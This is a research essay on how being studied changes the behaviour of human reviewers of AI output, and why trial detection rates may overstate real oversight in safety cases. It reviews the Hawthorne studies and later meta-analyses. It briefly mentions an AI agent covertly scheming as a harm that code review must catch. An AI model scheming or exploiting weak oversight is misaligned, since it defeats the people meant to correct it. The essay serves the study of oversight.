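# Observation Effects in Field Trials of Human-AI Collaboration Used as Safety Evidence

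## Field trials of supervised AI as safety evidence

A field trial of human-AI collaboration is a study in which people do their usual work, or something close to it, with an AI system while researchers record how they perform. Radiologists might read scans with a tool that marks suspect regions, or programmers might review code that an AI agent has written. Some trials assign people at random to work with or without the system, and others follow a single group for some weeks. Participants usually know about the study. They have signed a consent form and answered questions, and software may be recording their screens.

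People who know they are being studied may work differently from people doing the same job unstudied. An *observation effect* is any change in behaviour that comes from being studied or watched, whatever its direction or mechanism. The older term, *Hawthorne effect*, covers changes that come from awareness of being studied. Researchers still contest it, and *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) argues that the term has too many meanings to be of much use alone.

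These effects matter for AI safety because of *oversight*, in which a person checks an AI system's outputs or actions and has the power to reject or correct them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer's presence alone doesn't show that reduction. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) objects that many organisations treat a reviewer's presence as proof of effective oversight, and calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to do the job.

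A field trial is an obvious way to run such a test, but it tests people in the *observed condition*, where they know that someone is studying them. The decision concerns the *deployed condition*, the ordinary circumstances in which the oversight will operate. People may be watched there too, since many workplaces log and audit what staff do, so the important difference is how much more or less they are watched during the trial.

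### From a trial result to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other safety-critical industries later adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The standard definition ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". When the argument relies on a human overseer, that environment includes the overseer's workload, habits and state of mind on an ordinary working day.

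The writer of a safety case splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example for a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write product code. The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Of this, the case allows 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues aims of its own. That figure rests partly on a claim that code oversight, by automated checks and human reviewers, will stop at least a share E of harmful changes before they enter the codebase.

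E replaced a much vaguer assumption, made in an earlier Google DeepMind safety case, that a company's oversight would work on AI systems as it does on human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticized this analogy, citing automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), alert fatigue and time pressure, among other problems. Barrett and colleagues dropped the assumption from their example because no measurement was relevant to it. E is an improvement because a trial could show the claim to be false, although they have not yet given E a value or gathered the evidence for it.

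A trial of human reviewers can estimate the *detection rate*, the share of the AI's failures that the overseer catches. The remaining share is the *miss rate*. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year. If a trial estimates the detection rate at 90% but the true rate is 80%, overseers will miss 200 errors a year instead of the predicted 100, doubling the expected harm.

The same thing happens when a person and an AI check side by side. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 60%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). If the person spots only 70% after the study ends, this rises to 12% (0.3 × 0.4).

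"Catching" also needs a definition. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, researchers inserted known errors, called *planted failures*, to see whether anyone would notice them. Experts registered disagreement with 44% of these failures but rarely revised their own ratings. The 44% therefore measures how often experts noticed errors, and a safety case that relies on correction cannot use it as a correction rate.

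*READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as either a measured quantity or an openly declared assumption. The rule is sensible, but applying a rate measured under observation to deployment also assumes that the overseers will behave the same way there.

### Levels and differences

How much this assumption matters depends on whether the claim is about a level, such as "overseers catch 90% of failures", or a difference, such as "overseers with tool A catch more failures than overseers with tool B". The robotics example includes both. E is a level, but part of the planned evidence is a trial that measures a difference between reviewers who see the agent's own explanation of each code change and reviewers who don't. The researchers would record how many faults each group catches, and whether catch rates drop as the reviewers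 work through more changes. The trial would also produce levels as a by-product, and researchers might be tempted to use them to estimate E.

Suppose overseers in deployment catch 80% of failures with tool A and 70% with tool B. The table shows what a trial would find under three observation effects.

| Condition | Tool A | Tool B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
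| Observed: adds 10 points with both tools | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Observed: adds 10 points with A, 2 with B | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Observed: adds 4 points with A, 14 with B | 84% | 84% | none |

When observation adds ten percentage points to the detection rate in both arms, the trial measures the difference between them correctly but overstates both rates. A developer who quotes the 90% measured in the trial implies a miss rate of 10%, when the true rate is 20%. When observation has a stronger effect in one arm, the measured difference is also wrong, and it can grow, vanish or change sign. If *d* is the deployed detection rate and *e* the observation effect, the trial measures *d*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>A</sub> for tool A and *d*<sub>B</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> for tool B. The error in tool A's rate is *e*<sub>A</sub>, and the error in the difference is *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>.

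An observation effect that is equal in both arms leaves the difference in percentage points unchanged, but it can still distort a claim about relative risk. In deployment, tool A cuts the miss rate from 30% to 20%, a reduction of a third. In the trial, where observation lowers the miss rate by ten points in both arms, tool A cuts it from 20% to 10%, a reduction of a half.

Randomisation does not solve this problem. It makes the two groups alike at the start, but it cannot ensure that being studied affects both equally once they have different tools. McCambridge and colleagues use the term "additivity assumption" for the belief that it can, and they regard this belief as untenable in trials of behavioural treatments. If taking part in the research already pushes people most of the way to the desired behaviour, the treatment can add little, and the trial understates its effect. If taking part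 prepares people to benefit from the treatment, the trial overstates its effect. As an example of overstatement, they cite a study in which a long questionnaire on sexual behaviour made adolescents more receptive to a programme on condom use.

Observation could improve reviewers' performance more with a worse oversight tool or with a better one. If reviewers already catch 95% of failures with a tool, observation can add at most five percentage points, while a worse tool leaves more room for improvement. But extra effort helps more when a tool displays its sources than when it gives reviewers nothing to check.

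A comparable case in medicine is BEST TRIP, which tested two protocols for treating severe brain injury, one with a monitor and one without, in hospitals that had previously used no protocol. *Benefits of protocolization in improving neurotrauma care* describes the worry that adopting any protocol may have improved care in the unmonitored group. That would have narrowed the measured difference between the groups and made the unmonitored group's results a poor guide to other hospitals. The improvement would have come more from the protocol than from being observed, but an improvement caused by observation would narrow the difference in the same way.

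### How being studied changes supervision

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work: overseers need knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. Fatigue undermines overseers' control over their actions, and poor working conditions undermine their intentions. A study can probably change both within a day. It does much less to change overseers' knowledge or power, since agreeing to take part doesn't give them the authority to stop the system.

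The simplest mechanism is effort. A reviewer who expects a researcher to count the misses reads more slowly and opens the source documents, so detection should rise, and false alarms may too. But participants direct their effort toward whatever they believe the researchers are measuring. If the researchers visibly time the work, some participants will put the extra effort into speed, and detection may fall.

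People also change their behaviour because of what they think the researcher wants, which is called a *demand effect*. Psychologists have long described participants who try to be "good subjects" in this sense. Overseers who think a trial is meant to show how much time an AI tool saves have a reason to approve its output with little checking. If they are told instead that the trial is a study of vigilance, they have a reason to reject more.

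*Image concern*, worry about how one's conduct looks to others, can also affect how people rely on AI. A doctor who does not want to seem dependent on a machine may catch errors by redoing its work by hand, or introduce errors by overruling it when it is right. In a firm whose managers are pressing staff to adopt AI, the same worry could encourage staff to accept its output visibly. Survey researchers have studied a closely related effect, impression management, which *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) places among the biases that come from taking part in research.

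Finally, participants learn from the questions. *Measurement reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by being asked about it, tested on it or recorded doing it. *Research participation effects* gives the example of a survey question about cycling, which may lead someone who owns a bicycle to ride it more but is less likely to affect someone who doesn't own one. Similarly, a questionnaire about how often reviewers check an AI's citations may lead a reviewer with spare time to start checking them, while a reviewer with forty cases waiting will carry on as before. The questionnaire can also misdirect reviewers if they attend to citations at the expense of dosages. What participants learn may outlast the study, whereas any extra effort they make because they are being recorded probably stops when the recording does.

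Theory does not settle whether observation improves or worsens supervision overall. The usual assumption that people supervise better when watched is reasonable if observation mainly affects how hard they work and they know they are meant to catch errors. It is weaker if they believe the sponsor hopes for smooth adoption. The effect may even reverse if conditions are stricter in deployment than in the trial. For example, staff who normally sign every approval and are subject to audit could relax in a trial that promises anonymity and no consequences for their appraisals.

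### Other differences between trial and deployment

A gap between a trial and later use need not come from observation at all. At least five other things can produce one:

- **Volunteer selection.** People who agree to take part may be more careful, or keener on AI, than colleagues who decline. Nobody has to change their behaviour for this to bias the result.
- **Novelty.** Participants may give a new tool attention that they will not give it in its second year. They may also be clumsy with it at first, so this can push either way.
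- **Artificial stakes.** In a made-up task nothing breaks when a failure slips past. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that empirical work on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that research on how users oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.
- **Unusual failure frequency.** Researchers with a few hours of each participant's time need enough failures to count, so they often supply more than the work would. Someone who has just met an error tends to look for the next one. Someone who has seen none for a month may have stopped looking.
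- **Growing complacency.** Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that overseers tire of approving requests, lose skill, and disengage from systems that seldom need them. This can begin quickly, as it did among the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

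An *unobtrusive measure*, one taken without people noticing it or changing their work for it, removes observation effects, but it does not account for complacency if researchers take it in the first week. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) accordingly holds that a safety case which lists human intervention as a safeguard should state how the organisation will maintain the necessary skill. Anyone who applies a *discount*, an adjustment to an observed result before using it as an estimate for the deployed condition, therefore has to know whether it is meant to cover observation effects or complacency. The two may be hard to separate in a short trial, because being watched can itself hold off complacency.

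### What trial practitioners report

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with experts about the difficulties of running uplift studies. These studies measure how far access to an AI system changes human performance on a task relative to a control group. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Most of them worked at American universities and independent research institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials with a control arm. The median study had 110 participants, and most studies recruited whoever was convenient to reach. Two people independently coded each transcript, and the team grouped the results under ten methodological challenges.

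One of the ten is expectancy effects. Participants work directly with the AI system, so researchers can seldom blind them to whether they have it. Their results may then reflect what they expect of AI as well as what it can do. Blinding the people who score the work helps only partly. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether expectation is a nuisance to remove or a normal part of using AI. For oversight, the second view has some merit, because overseers will still have expectations of the system when they work with it after the trial. Expectancy effects are distinct from the effects of knowing one is being studied, since a participant could know that an AI is involved without knowing that a trial is under way.

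Another of the ten is the gap between what trials measure and what safety decisions need. One expert complained that people conflate how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform some years after launch, once they had become much better at using it. Others stressed that a study covers only some of the routes by which harm could occur, and that participants often stand in for the people the study is meant to be about, as when law students replaced practising lawyers because lawyers' time costs too much. The gap is even wider for oversight. A randomised design suits uplift because uplift is by definition a difference, but a detection rate is a level, which a control group does not make more accurate.

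None of the ten headings or the interview codes concerns being observed, though the codebook lists "research monitoring" among several incentives that may keep participants motivated and compliant. This omission is only weak evidence that the problem is small, because the interviewers asked for challenges specific to AI, and observation effects long predate AI. One remedy the experts proposed could make the problem worse. To stop control groups from secretly using AI, they suggested monitoring those groups' AI use and removing anyone who breaks the rules. If researchers monitor the control arm more closely than the other arm, observation affects it more strongly and can also bias the measured difference between the two.

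## The Hawthorne experiments and later reviews

The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago where the Western Electric Company made telephone equipment for AT&T. Between 1924 and 1933, engineers, managers and academics studied how working conditions there affected output. Textbooks have long cited their work as proof that attention alone makes people work harder. If attention alone did this, anyone assessing a field trial of oversight would have a reason to adjust the results downward, and perhaps an estimate of how much.

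### The illumination experiments

The earliest studies, from November 1924 to April 1927, tested whether better lighting raises output. Western Electric ran them with a committee of the National Research Council whose honorary chairman was Thomas Edison. The electrical industry hoped for evidence that factories should install more lighting. The workers were women in three departments who mostly assembled relays (switches used in telephone exchanges) or wound coils of wire. The experimenters varied the artificial light and recorded how many units the women completed in a given time.

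Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, reconstruct the timeline of the lighting experiments. All three departments took part in the first winter, when artificial light ranged from the original 4 foot-candles to 36. (A foot-candle is roughly the light a candle casts on a surface one foot away.) The experimenters paused for the summer, when daylight was plentiful, and from February 1926 they continued in only one department, room 1. In the last phase, its workers moved to a room with blacked-out windows. The experimenters lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, held it there for one day, and then raised it to 11. They told the workers about each change as it took effect.

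Two anecdotes from these years became famous through *Management and the Worker*, the 1939 book by Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric. In one, two women kept up their pace in light about as dim as moonlight. In the other, an electrician replaced the bulbs with identical ones, and the women said whether they preferred the old light or the new. The second anecdote covers only what the women said, so it is not evidence about their output.

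### The relay assembly test room

In April 1927 the researchers began a five-year study of five women who assembled relays from about 35 small parts. Rice reports in *The Hawthorne defect* that they first measured the women's output for two weeks at their usual benches, without telling them. They then moved the women to a separate room, where counters recorded each worker's relays and an observer kept a log. Over the following years the researchers varied the rest breaks, the length of the working day and the number of working days in the week.

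*Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) lists other changes, including a smaller room with more uniform lighting, fewer types of relay to assemble, more freedom to talk, and an observer who took over some of the supervision. From the eighth week, the women's pay depended on the output of their own small group instead of a much larger one. In January 1928, managers replaced two of the five women for talking too much and producing too little. The Depression also began during the experiment, in late 1929.

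Hourly output rose from about 50 relays per worker to about 72. The popular story depends mainly on the autumn of 1928, when the researchers removed the scheduled breaks and restored the full working week. The table gives group averages from *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978).

| Dates | Conditions | Net hours a week | Relays per hour | Relays per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1927 | Usual benches, measured secretly | 48.0 | 49.7 | 2,386 |
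| May–June 1927 | Test room, no breaks | 48.0 | 49.1 | 2,357 |
| June–August 1927 | Small-group pay, no breaks | 48.0 | 51.0 | 2,448 |
| July–September 1928 | Breaks, five-day week, two workers replaced | 41.7 | 62.8 | 2,617 |
| September–November 1928 | No breaks, full week | 48.0 | 60.7 | 2,914 |
| November 1928–June 1929 | Breaks restored | 45.7 | 66.5 | 3,039 |

Weekly output rose when the researchers removed the breaks, but only because the women worked longer. Their hourly output fell, and it recovered when the breaks came back. Even so, they produced 19% more per hour in the autumn of 1928 than in the summer of 1927, with the same hours, breaks and pay system. The researchers were observing them in both periods, so observation alone cannot easily account for the gain.

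The first two rows come closest to a direct test of observation. When the women moved from benches where the researchers secretly measured their output to a room where the women knew about the study, their output fell slightly. This evidence is weak because there were only five women and the disruption of the move may have hidden a gain.

In another study at the plant, researchers moved 14 men who assembled telephone equipment into a special room and observed them without changing their work or pay. Their output did not rise, which is even harder to reconcile with the legend. According to Rice, the men had an informal understanding that they would complete two units a day, and they disapproved of anyone who worked faster. Observation might have just as little effect on the output of AI reviewers who share a view of how many cases make a fair day's work.

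### How the popular story arose

Nobody published a full report on the lighting experiments at the time. Elton Mayo, a Harvard professor who advised the company from 1928, and Roethlisberger and Dickson wrote the best-known accounts of the research. They credited the gains in the relay room largely to better relations among the workers and with their supervisors. The psychologist John French introduced the term "Hawthorne effect" in 1953, writing that careful studies had traced the increases to the women's special social position and treatment. Jones points out that French gave no reference for these studies, and that *Management and the Worker* contains no statistical analysis beyond simple correlations.

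Textbook authors then simplified the story further. In one version from 1982, output rose with every change and kept rising even after the experimenters brought back poor lighting and took away the breaks and incentive pay. This version combines the lighting and relay studies and describes a result that neither produced.

Brannigan and Zwerman (2001), in *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"*, suggest that the Hawthorne story survived because it suited a wider move from management by intimidation to management by cooperation. They argue that the story's admirers treated the idea as separate from the evidence for it, so criticism of the data did not weaken the idea.

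### The recovered lighting data

Most scholars believed that the lighting data no longer existed until Levitt and List found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data from the first winter largely match the legend. Output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then slipped back after the experiments stopped in April. In the second round, output rose again, reaching about 20% above the starting level in room 1. But it also rose in the other two rooms, where the experiments had ended, and fell in all three the next summer, which suggests that the summer declines were seasonal.

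The jumps in output attributed to lighting changes were part of an ordinary weekly pattern. Staff altered the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and always rose sharply on Mondays. Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays with and without a lighting change. Once they controlled for weather, holidays, defective parts and long-run trends, the combined effect on the day of a change and the day after was close to zero. Researchers running a trial of AI oversight could mistake a similar pattern for an observation effect if, for example, they always observed the first shift after a weekend.

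Levitt and List did find two weaker signs of an effect. The first was that output ran 3–4% above its earlier level while experiments were under way, after allowing for trends and the amount of light. This estimate mainly compares room 1, where the experiments continued, with the rooms where they had stopped, so anything else that raised output in room 1 would inflate it. The gain disappeared when they controlled for differences between rooms and months, so output did not jump when experiments started or drop when they stopped. An effect that built up slowly could still have gone undetected.

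The other sign comes from comparing artificial light with daylight. The workers knew that the experimenters controlled the lamps but not the weather, so if they were responding to the experiment, their output should have followed artificial light more closely than daylight. It did follow artificial light slightly more closely, but a typical change in artificial light (one standard deviation) moved output by less than 1%, and the relationship was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Lamps may also light a workbench more usefully than windows do, which would produce the same pattern even if being studied had no effect.

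In *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, Izawa, French and Hedge (2011) analysed copies of the records held at Cornell University. They found that lighting had an effect in the first part of the first experiment, but the effect did not recur, and they judged all three experiments seriously flawed.

### Rival readings of the relay data

Output in the relay room certainly rose, but the cause is disputed. In a 1974 analysis that Rice describes, the psychologist H. M. Parsons attributed the rise to a combination of pay and feedback. The women could check their counters, and the supervisor posted daily totals on the wall. In the observer's log, one woman remarks that she is about 15 relays behind the previous day. Because the group was small, each woman's extra effort also visibly affected her pay.

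Parsons's best evidence is a second group of five women, who switched to small-group pay but stayed on the factory floor without regular access to their own output figures. Their output rose by about 12%, then stayed level until the old pay system returned, when it fell back. Parsons concluded that the test room's output kept climbing because its workers could see their results. He also thought that five years of practice had made them faster.

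Rice presents this as a refutation of the Hawthorne effect. It does count against the idea that attention alone raised output, but the counters were there because of the research. If an AI trial shows reviewers their own catch rates and this makes them more careful, the improvement is an observation effect and may disappear when the researchers remove the display.

Franke and Kaul attribute most of the rise in output to discipline. They ran a regression on average output in 23 periods and found that three variables accounted for 97% of the variation in hourly output: the replacement of two workers (79%), the Depression (14%) and scheduled rest time (4%). On this reading, output rose mainly because managers replaced two women with better workers, which also warned the others, and fear of unemployment explained much of the remaining increase.

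The 79% is uncertain because the variable for discipline is zero in every period before the replacement and one in every period after it. The variable can therefore also pick up the effects of anything else that differed between the first nine months and the next four years, including practice. Still, output per hour jumped from 55.9 relays to 61.9 when the new workers arrived, and Franke and Kaul found that the three women who remained also produced more afterwards.

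Jones asked more narrowly whether output responded to experimental changes regardless of what was changed. Using weekly data, he examined 24 major changes and then a broader set covering 88 weeks. He controlled for the direct effects of rest, working days, illness and other factors, and found "slender or no evidence" of a common effect. Most estimates were small; some were positive and others negative.

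This refutes the claim that every change raised output. But Jones acknowledges that the five years could instead count as one long experiment with continuous special treatment. Because there was no control group, the study would then provide only one data point. This interpretation is the one that matters for a field trial, where participants usually know throughout that researchers are studying them. We cannot determine from the relay data whether continuous special treatment affected output, or by how much.

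Brannigan and Zwerman partly defend the original researchers. They argue that critics should not credit the new pay system alone for the results, because it was introduced alongside new social relations and the volunteers had their own motives.

### The case that the effect is a myth

Kompier (2006), in *The “Hawthorne effect” is a myth, but what keeps the story going?*, argues that the original data contain no proof of the effect, even if one overlooks the flawed methods. Hilda Bastian takes a similar view in Scientific American's *The Hawthorne effect* and adds that researchers who looked for it elsewhere mostly failed to find it. She cites John Adair's 1984 review of education studies, in which only 7 of the 40 studies that had controlled for a Hawthorne effect found any evidence of one, and only 4 of the 13 that set out to establish its existence did so.

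Bastian also objects that critics can use the term to dismiss almost any result without showing that being studied changed anything. Her position is more moderate than the word "myth" suggests, since she accepts that research sometimes alters what it measures and denies only that it always does.

### The 2014 review and its odds ratios

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Eight were randomised trials, five were quasi-experiments (comparisons without proper randomisation) and six were observational. Some tested whether answering questions changes behaviour, and others tested whether being watched or knowing about a study does. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small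 to tell.

McCambridge and colleagues pooled the fourteen studies that had yes-or-no outcomes and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If overseers catch 80% of failures, the odds of a catch are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. At 90% they are 9. The odds ratio between the two is 9 / 4 = 2.25, although the detection rate has risen only by a factor of 1.125 (the relative risk). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

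The pooled figure across all 14 studies was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). It was 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) for the eight studies of people who were observed or knew about the research. For the randomised trials alone it was 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which is compatible with no effect.

McCambridge and colleagues call these figures odds ratios in their text but relative risks in the legend to their chart, and the data fit relative risks. In one Swedish study, 95% of people interviewed before an election voted, against 93% of those interviewed afterwards, which gives a relative risk of 1.02 and an odds ratio of about 1.43. Leaving this study out raises the pooled figure for answering questions from 1.07 to 1.11, which is consistent with the study having entered the calculation as 1.02 but not as 1.43.

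McCambridge and colleagues distrust the pooled figure for a different reason. They call their review an "apples and oranges" exercise, since it combines questionnaires about drinking with audio recordings of doctors' consultations. The results vary accordingly, with an I² (the estimated share of variation between studies that exceeds chance) of 93% overall and 82% for the studies of observation. An average of such different results is a poor guide to any one setting. The confidence interval doesn't show where the next study's result is likely to fall, because it describes only the uncertainty about the average.

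Among professionals, the effect of being studied may depend heavily on the task. Paediatricians prescribed far fewer unnecessary antibiotics when researchers were recording them, but obstetricians who knew their accuracy was being studied estimated babies' weights no better than before. This may be because doctors can choose to prescribe less but cannot judge weight more accurately just by deciding to. Checking AI output probably involves both kinds of task, since a reviewer can choose to open a source document but may still miss the error.

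McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that researchers should stop using the term without qualification. They argue that it has not led to important advances in about 60 years, and that researchers probably use it most often to explain disappointing results after the fact. They propose "research participation effects" as a starting point, so that researchers have to specify which aspect of participation changed which behaviour, and how.

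### The 2022 review of primary care

Before writing *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022), Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues tested whether posters and pamphlets in French doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose by about 3% in both arms of the trial, while coverage across the district fell by 2.4%. To find out whether taking part could explain the difference, they reviewed research published between January 2012, where the searches for the 2014 review had stopped, and March 2022. They pooled 15 studies of outpatients, primary care and healthy people.

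The overall odds ratio was 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75), but it depended heavily on the quality of the studies.

| Studies | Number | Odds ratio | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 1.41 | 1.13 to 1.75 | 97% |
| Randomised trials | 6 | 1.08 | 0.98 to 1.19 | 57% |
| Observational studies | 5 | 1.80 | 1.22 to 2.66 | 97% |
| High or moderate level of evidence | 8 | 1.04 | 0.99 to 1.09 | 13% |
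| Low level of evidence | 7 | 1.79 | 1.27 to 2.50 | 95% |

The 1.04 from the randomised trials is fair evidence for the view that the effect is a myth, but it does not settle the matter for oversight, because those trials mostly measured things such as sleep, pain and drinking, and few studied professionals at work. All six observational studies in the 2014 review examined health professionals, often under direct observation. Three other studies of health professionals had control groups and found no effect, but they relied on questionnaires, case reviews or mere awareness of a study. The larger figures from the observational studies could therefore reflect weaker methods, a stronger kind of observation, or both.

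Berkhout and colleagues suggest another reason why randomised trials show so little effect from taking part in research. Both groups take part, so the effect may largely cancel out when they are compared. If so, a small result gives some reassurance that observation doesn't distort differences between groups, but not that it leaves levels such as a detection rate unchanged.

Their definition is also much broader than an observation effect. It covers four biases, including selection, and two of the 15 studies compared people who agreed to take part with people who declined. Three others compared patients at enrolment with the same patients at randomisation. Patients often enrol when their symptoms are unusually bad, so some improvement would occur anyway (regression to the mean). Only four studies compared people who knew they were being observed or assessed with people who did not.

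Berkhout and colleagues eventually concluded that being studied had little effect in the flu trial, since the doctors had no forms to fill in and the results came from insurance records. They thought a more likely explanation was that the doctors who volunteered already believed in vaccination.

The wider literature they reviewed suggests that the effect varies with the person and the setting. Direct observation produced the largest changes, nurses reacted more than physicians, and the effect tended to fade in long studies as people grew used to being studied. They cite an earlier review of hand hygiene that reported effects from −6.9% to 65.3% and did not pool them.

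### Importing a standard correction factor

Suppose overseers in a trial catch 90% of an AI system's failures, and a developer wants to correct this figure with a published average. The table shows what the detection rate would be in deployment if observation had raised the odds of detection, or the rate itself, by the stated factor.

| Factor applied | Deployed detection rate | Misses per 1,000 failures |
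|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.0% | 100 |
| Odds ratio of 1.04 (better primary care studies) | 89.6% | 104 |
| 1.17 from the 2014 review, read as an odds ratio | 88.5% | 115 |
| Odds ratio of 1.41 (all primary care studies) | 86.5% | 135 |
| Odds ratio of 1.79 (weaker primary care studies) | 83.4% | 166 |
| 1.17 from the 2014 review, read as a relative risk | 76.9% | 231 |

The choice of factor can more than double the predicted number of misses. Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about the label on the 1.17, which alone doubles the predicted misses. A relative risk is also hard to transfer between settings. If overseers in deployment caught 90% of failures, multiplying by 1.17 would predict that they catch 105% in a trial.

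Someone who thinks the effect is a myth would make no correction and would ask anyone who wants a discount to show first that observation changed something. This is a reasonable rule for judging a finished experiment. It is riskier in a safety case, where leaving the 90% figure uncorrected means assuming that the observation effect is zero. Neither the Hawthorne data nor the reviews show that it is zero for professionals checking someone else's work.

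The reviews suggest that participation effects are real but depend on the task and setting. If so, any discount applied to a trial's results has to be based on measurements of similar people doing similar work under similar observation. The effect might even run in the opposite direction in trials of AI oversight. The published averages come mostly from health research, where participants can usually guess that the researchers hope for healthier habits or better care. If a demand effect instead leads overseers to approve AI output too readily, their measured detection rate is already too low, and dividing it by 1.17 would increase the error.

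## Trials that vary questioning, measurement and knowledge of the aim

The pooled estimates of the Hawthorne effect combine the effects of many ways of being studied. To separate them, some researchers have randomly assigned some participants to receive more of one component, such as extra assessments, a questionnaire or a statement of what the researchers expect. If the groups behave differently, that component is the likely cause.

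### Intensive and minimal follow-up

In *The Hawthorne Effect: a randomised, controlled trial*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) built such a comparison into a trial of ginkgo, a herbal extract, for dementia. They recruited 176 people in and around London and randomised them twice, once to ginkgo or a placebo and once to intensive or minimal follow-up. Researchers visited the intensive group at home for full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months. The minimal group had a shorter assessment at the start and a full one at six months.

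At six months the intensive group scored 2.0 points better on a 70-point test of cognition (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). Trials of standard dementia drugs have reported benefits of about this size. Ginkgo had no detectable effect. But people in the intensive group rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower (0.1 to 2.6) on a scale from 13 to 52. McCarney and colleagues suggest that frequent visits made people franker about their needs or more aware of their illness.

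The cognition result is uncertain. The intensive group had taken the test more often, and practice may have raised their scores even though the researchers changed the word lists at each visit. The people scoring the test knew who was in which group, and 36 participants were missing from the main analysis. McCarney and colleagues themselves doubt that joining a study improves cognition. Practice is also a concern in oversight trials, because reviewers who have already taken two tests on spotting AI errors will probably do better on the third than staff who have taken none.

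The extra visits did not detectably change the difference between ginkgo and placebo. This is consistent with observation shifting outcomes equally in both groups, but the trial was small enough to have missed a change in the difference.

### Questionnaires and later behaviour

Both of McCarney's groups knew they were in a study. Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, compared surveyed and unsurveyed people in five field studies. They randomly chose who would receive a household survey, then tracked the use of a related product without relying on self-reports. In three health studies, in Kenya and the Philippines, the survey increased the use of water treatment products or the take-up of health insurance. In one Philippine study, surveyed households were 25% more likely to take up insurance, even if the offer came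 several months after the interview. In two studies of small loans, in Morocco and India, the survey had no detectable effect on borrowing.

A wish to please the researchers probably does not explain the insurance result. Jed Friedman points out in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* that nobody contacted the households again after the interview, and that at most six of several hundred questions concerned insurance. Zwane and colleagues suggest instead that the survey drew people's attention to something they had neglected. They may already have been paying attention to borrowing. If this is right, a questionnaire will change reviewers' behaviour most when it mentions a check they rarely think about, such as whether a cited document exists.

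In *Learning from the experiences of pregnant women participating in a research study*, women who had filled in repeated hygiene questionnaires for a study of a virus in pregnancy similarly recalled wondering whether they should be doing the things listed. One said she had been more careful because she was in the study, and wondered how this was affecting the results.

Surveys can distort the estimated effect of a treatment as well as the measured levels of an outcome. Zwane and colleagues found that frequent questions about diarrhoea biased the estimated benefit of cleaner source water.

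*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants. Each trial compared people who answered questions with people who answered fewer or none. The result is a standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

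| Trials | Number | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 22 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Plans registered in advance | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Plans not registered in advance | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Objective outcome | 16 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Self-reported outcome | 27 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Physical activity | 5 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.34 |
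| Attendance at screening | 6 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.09 |

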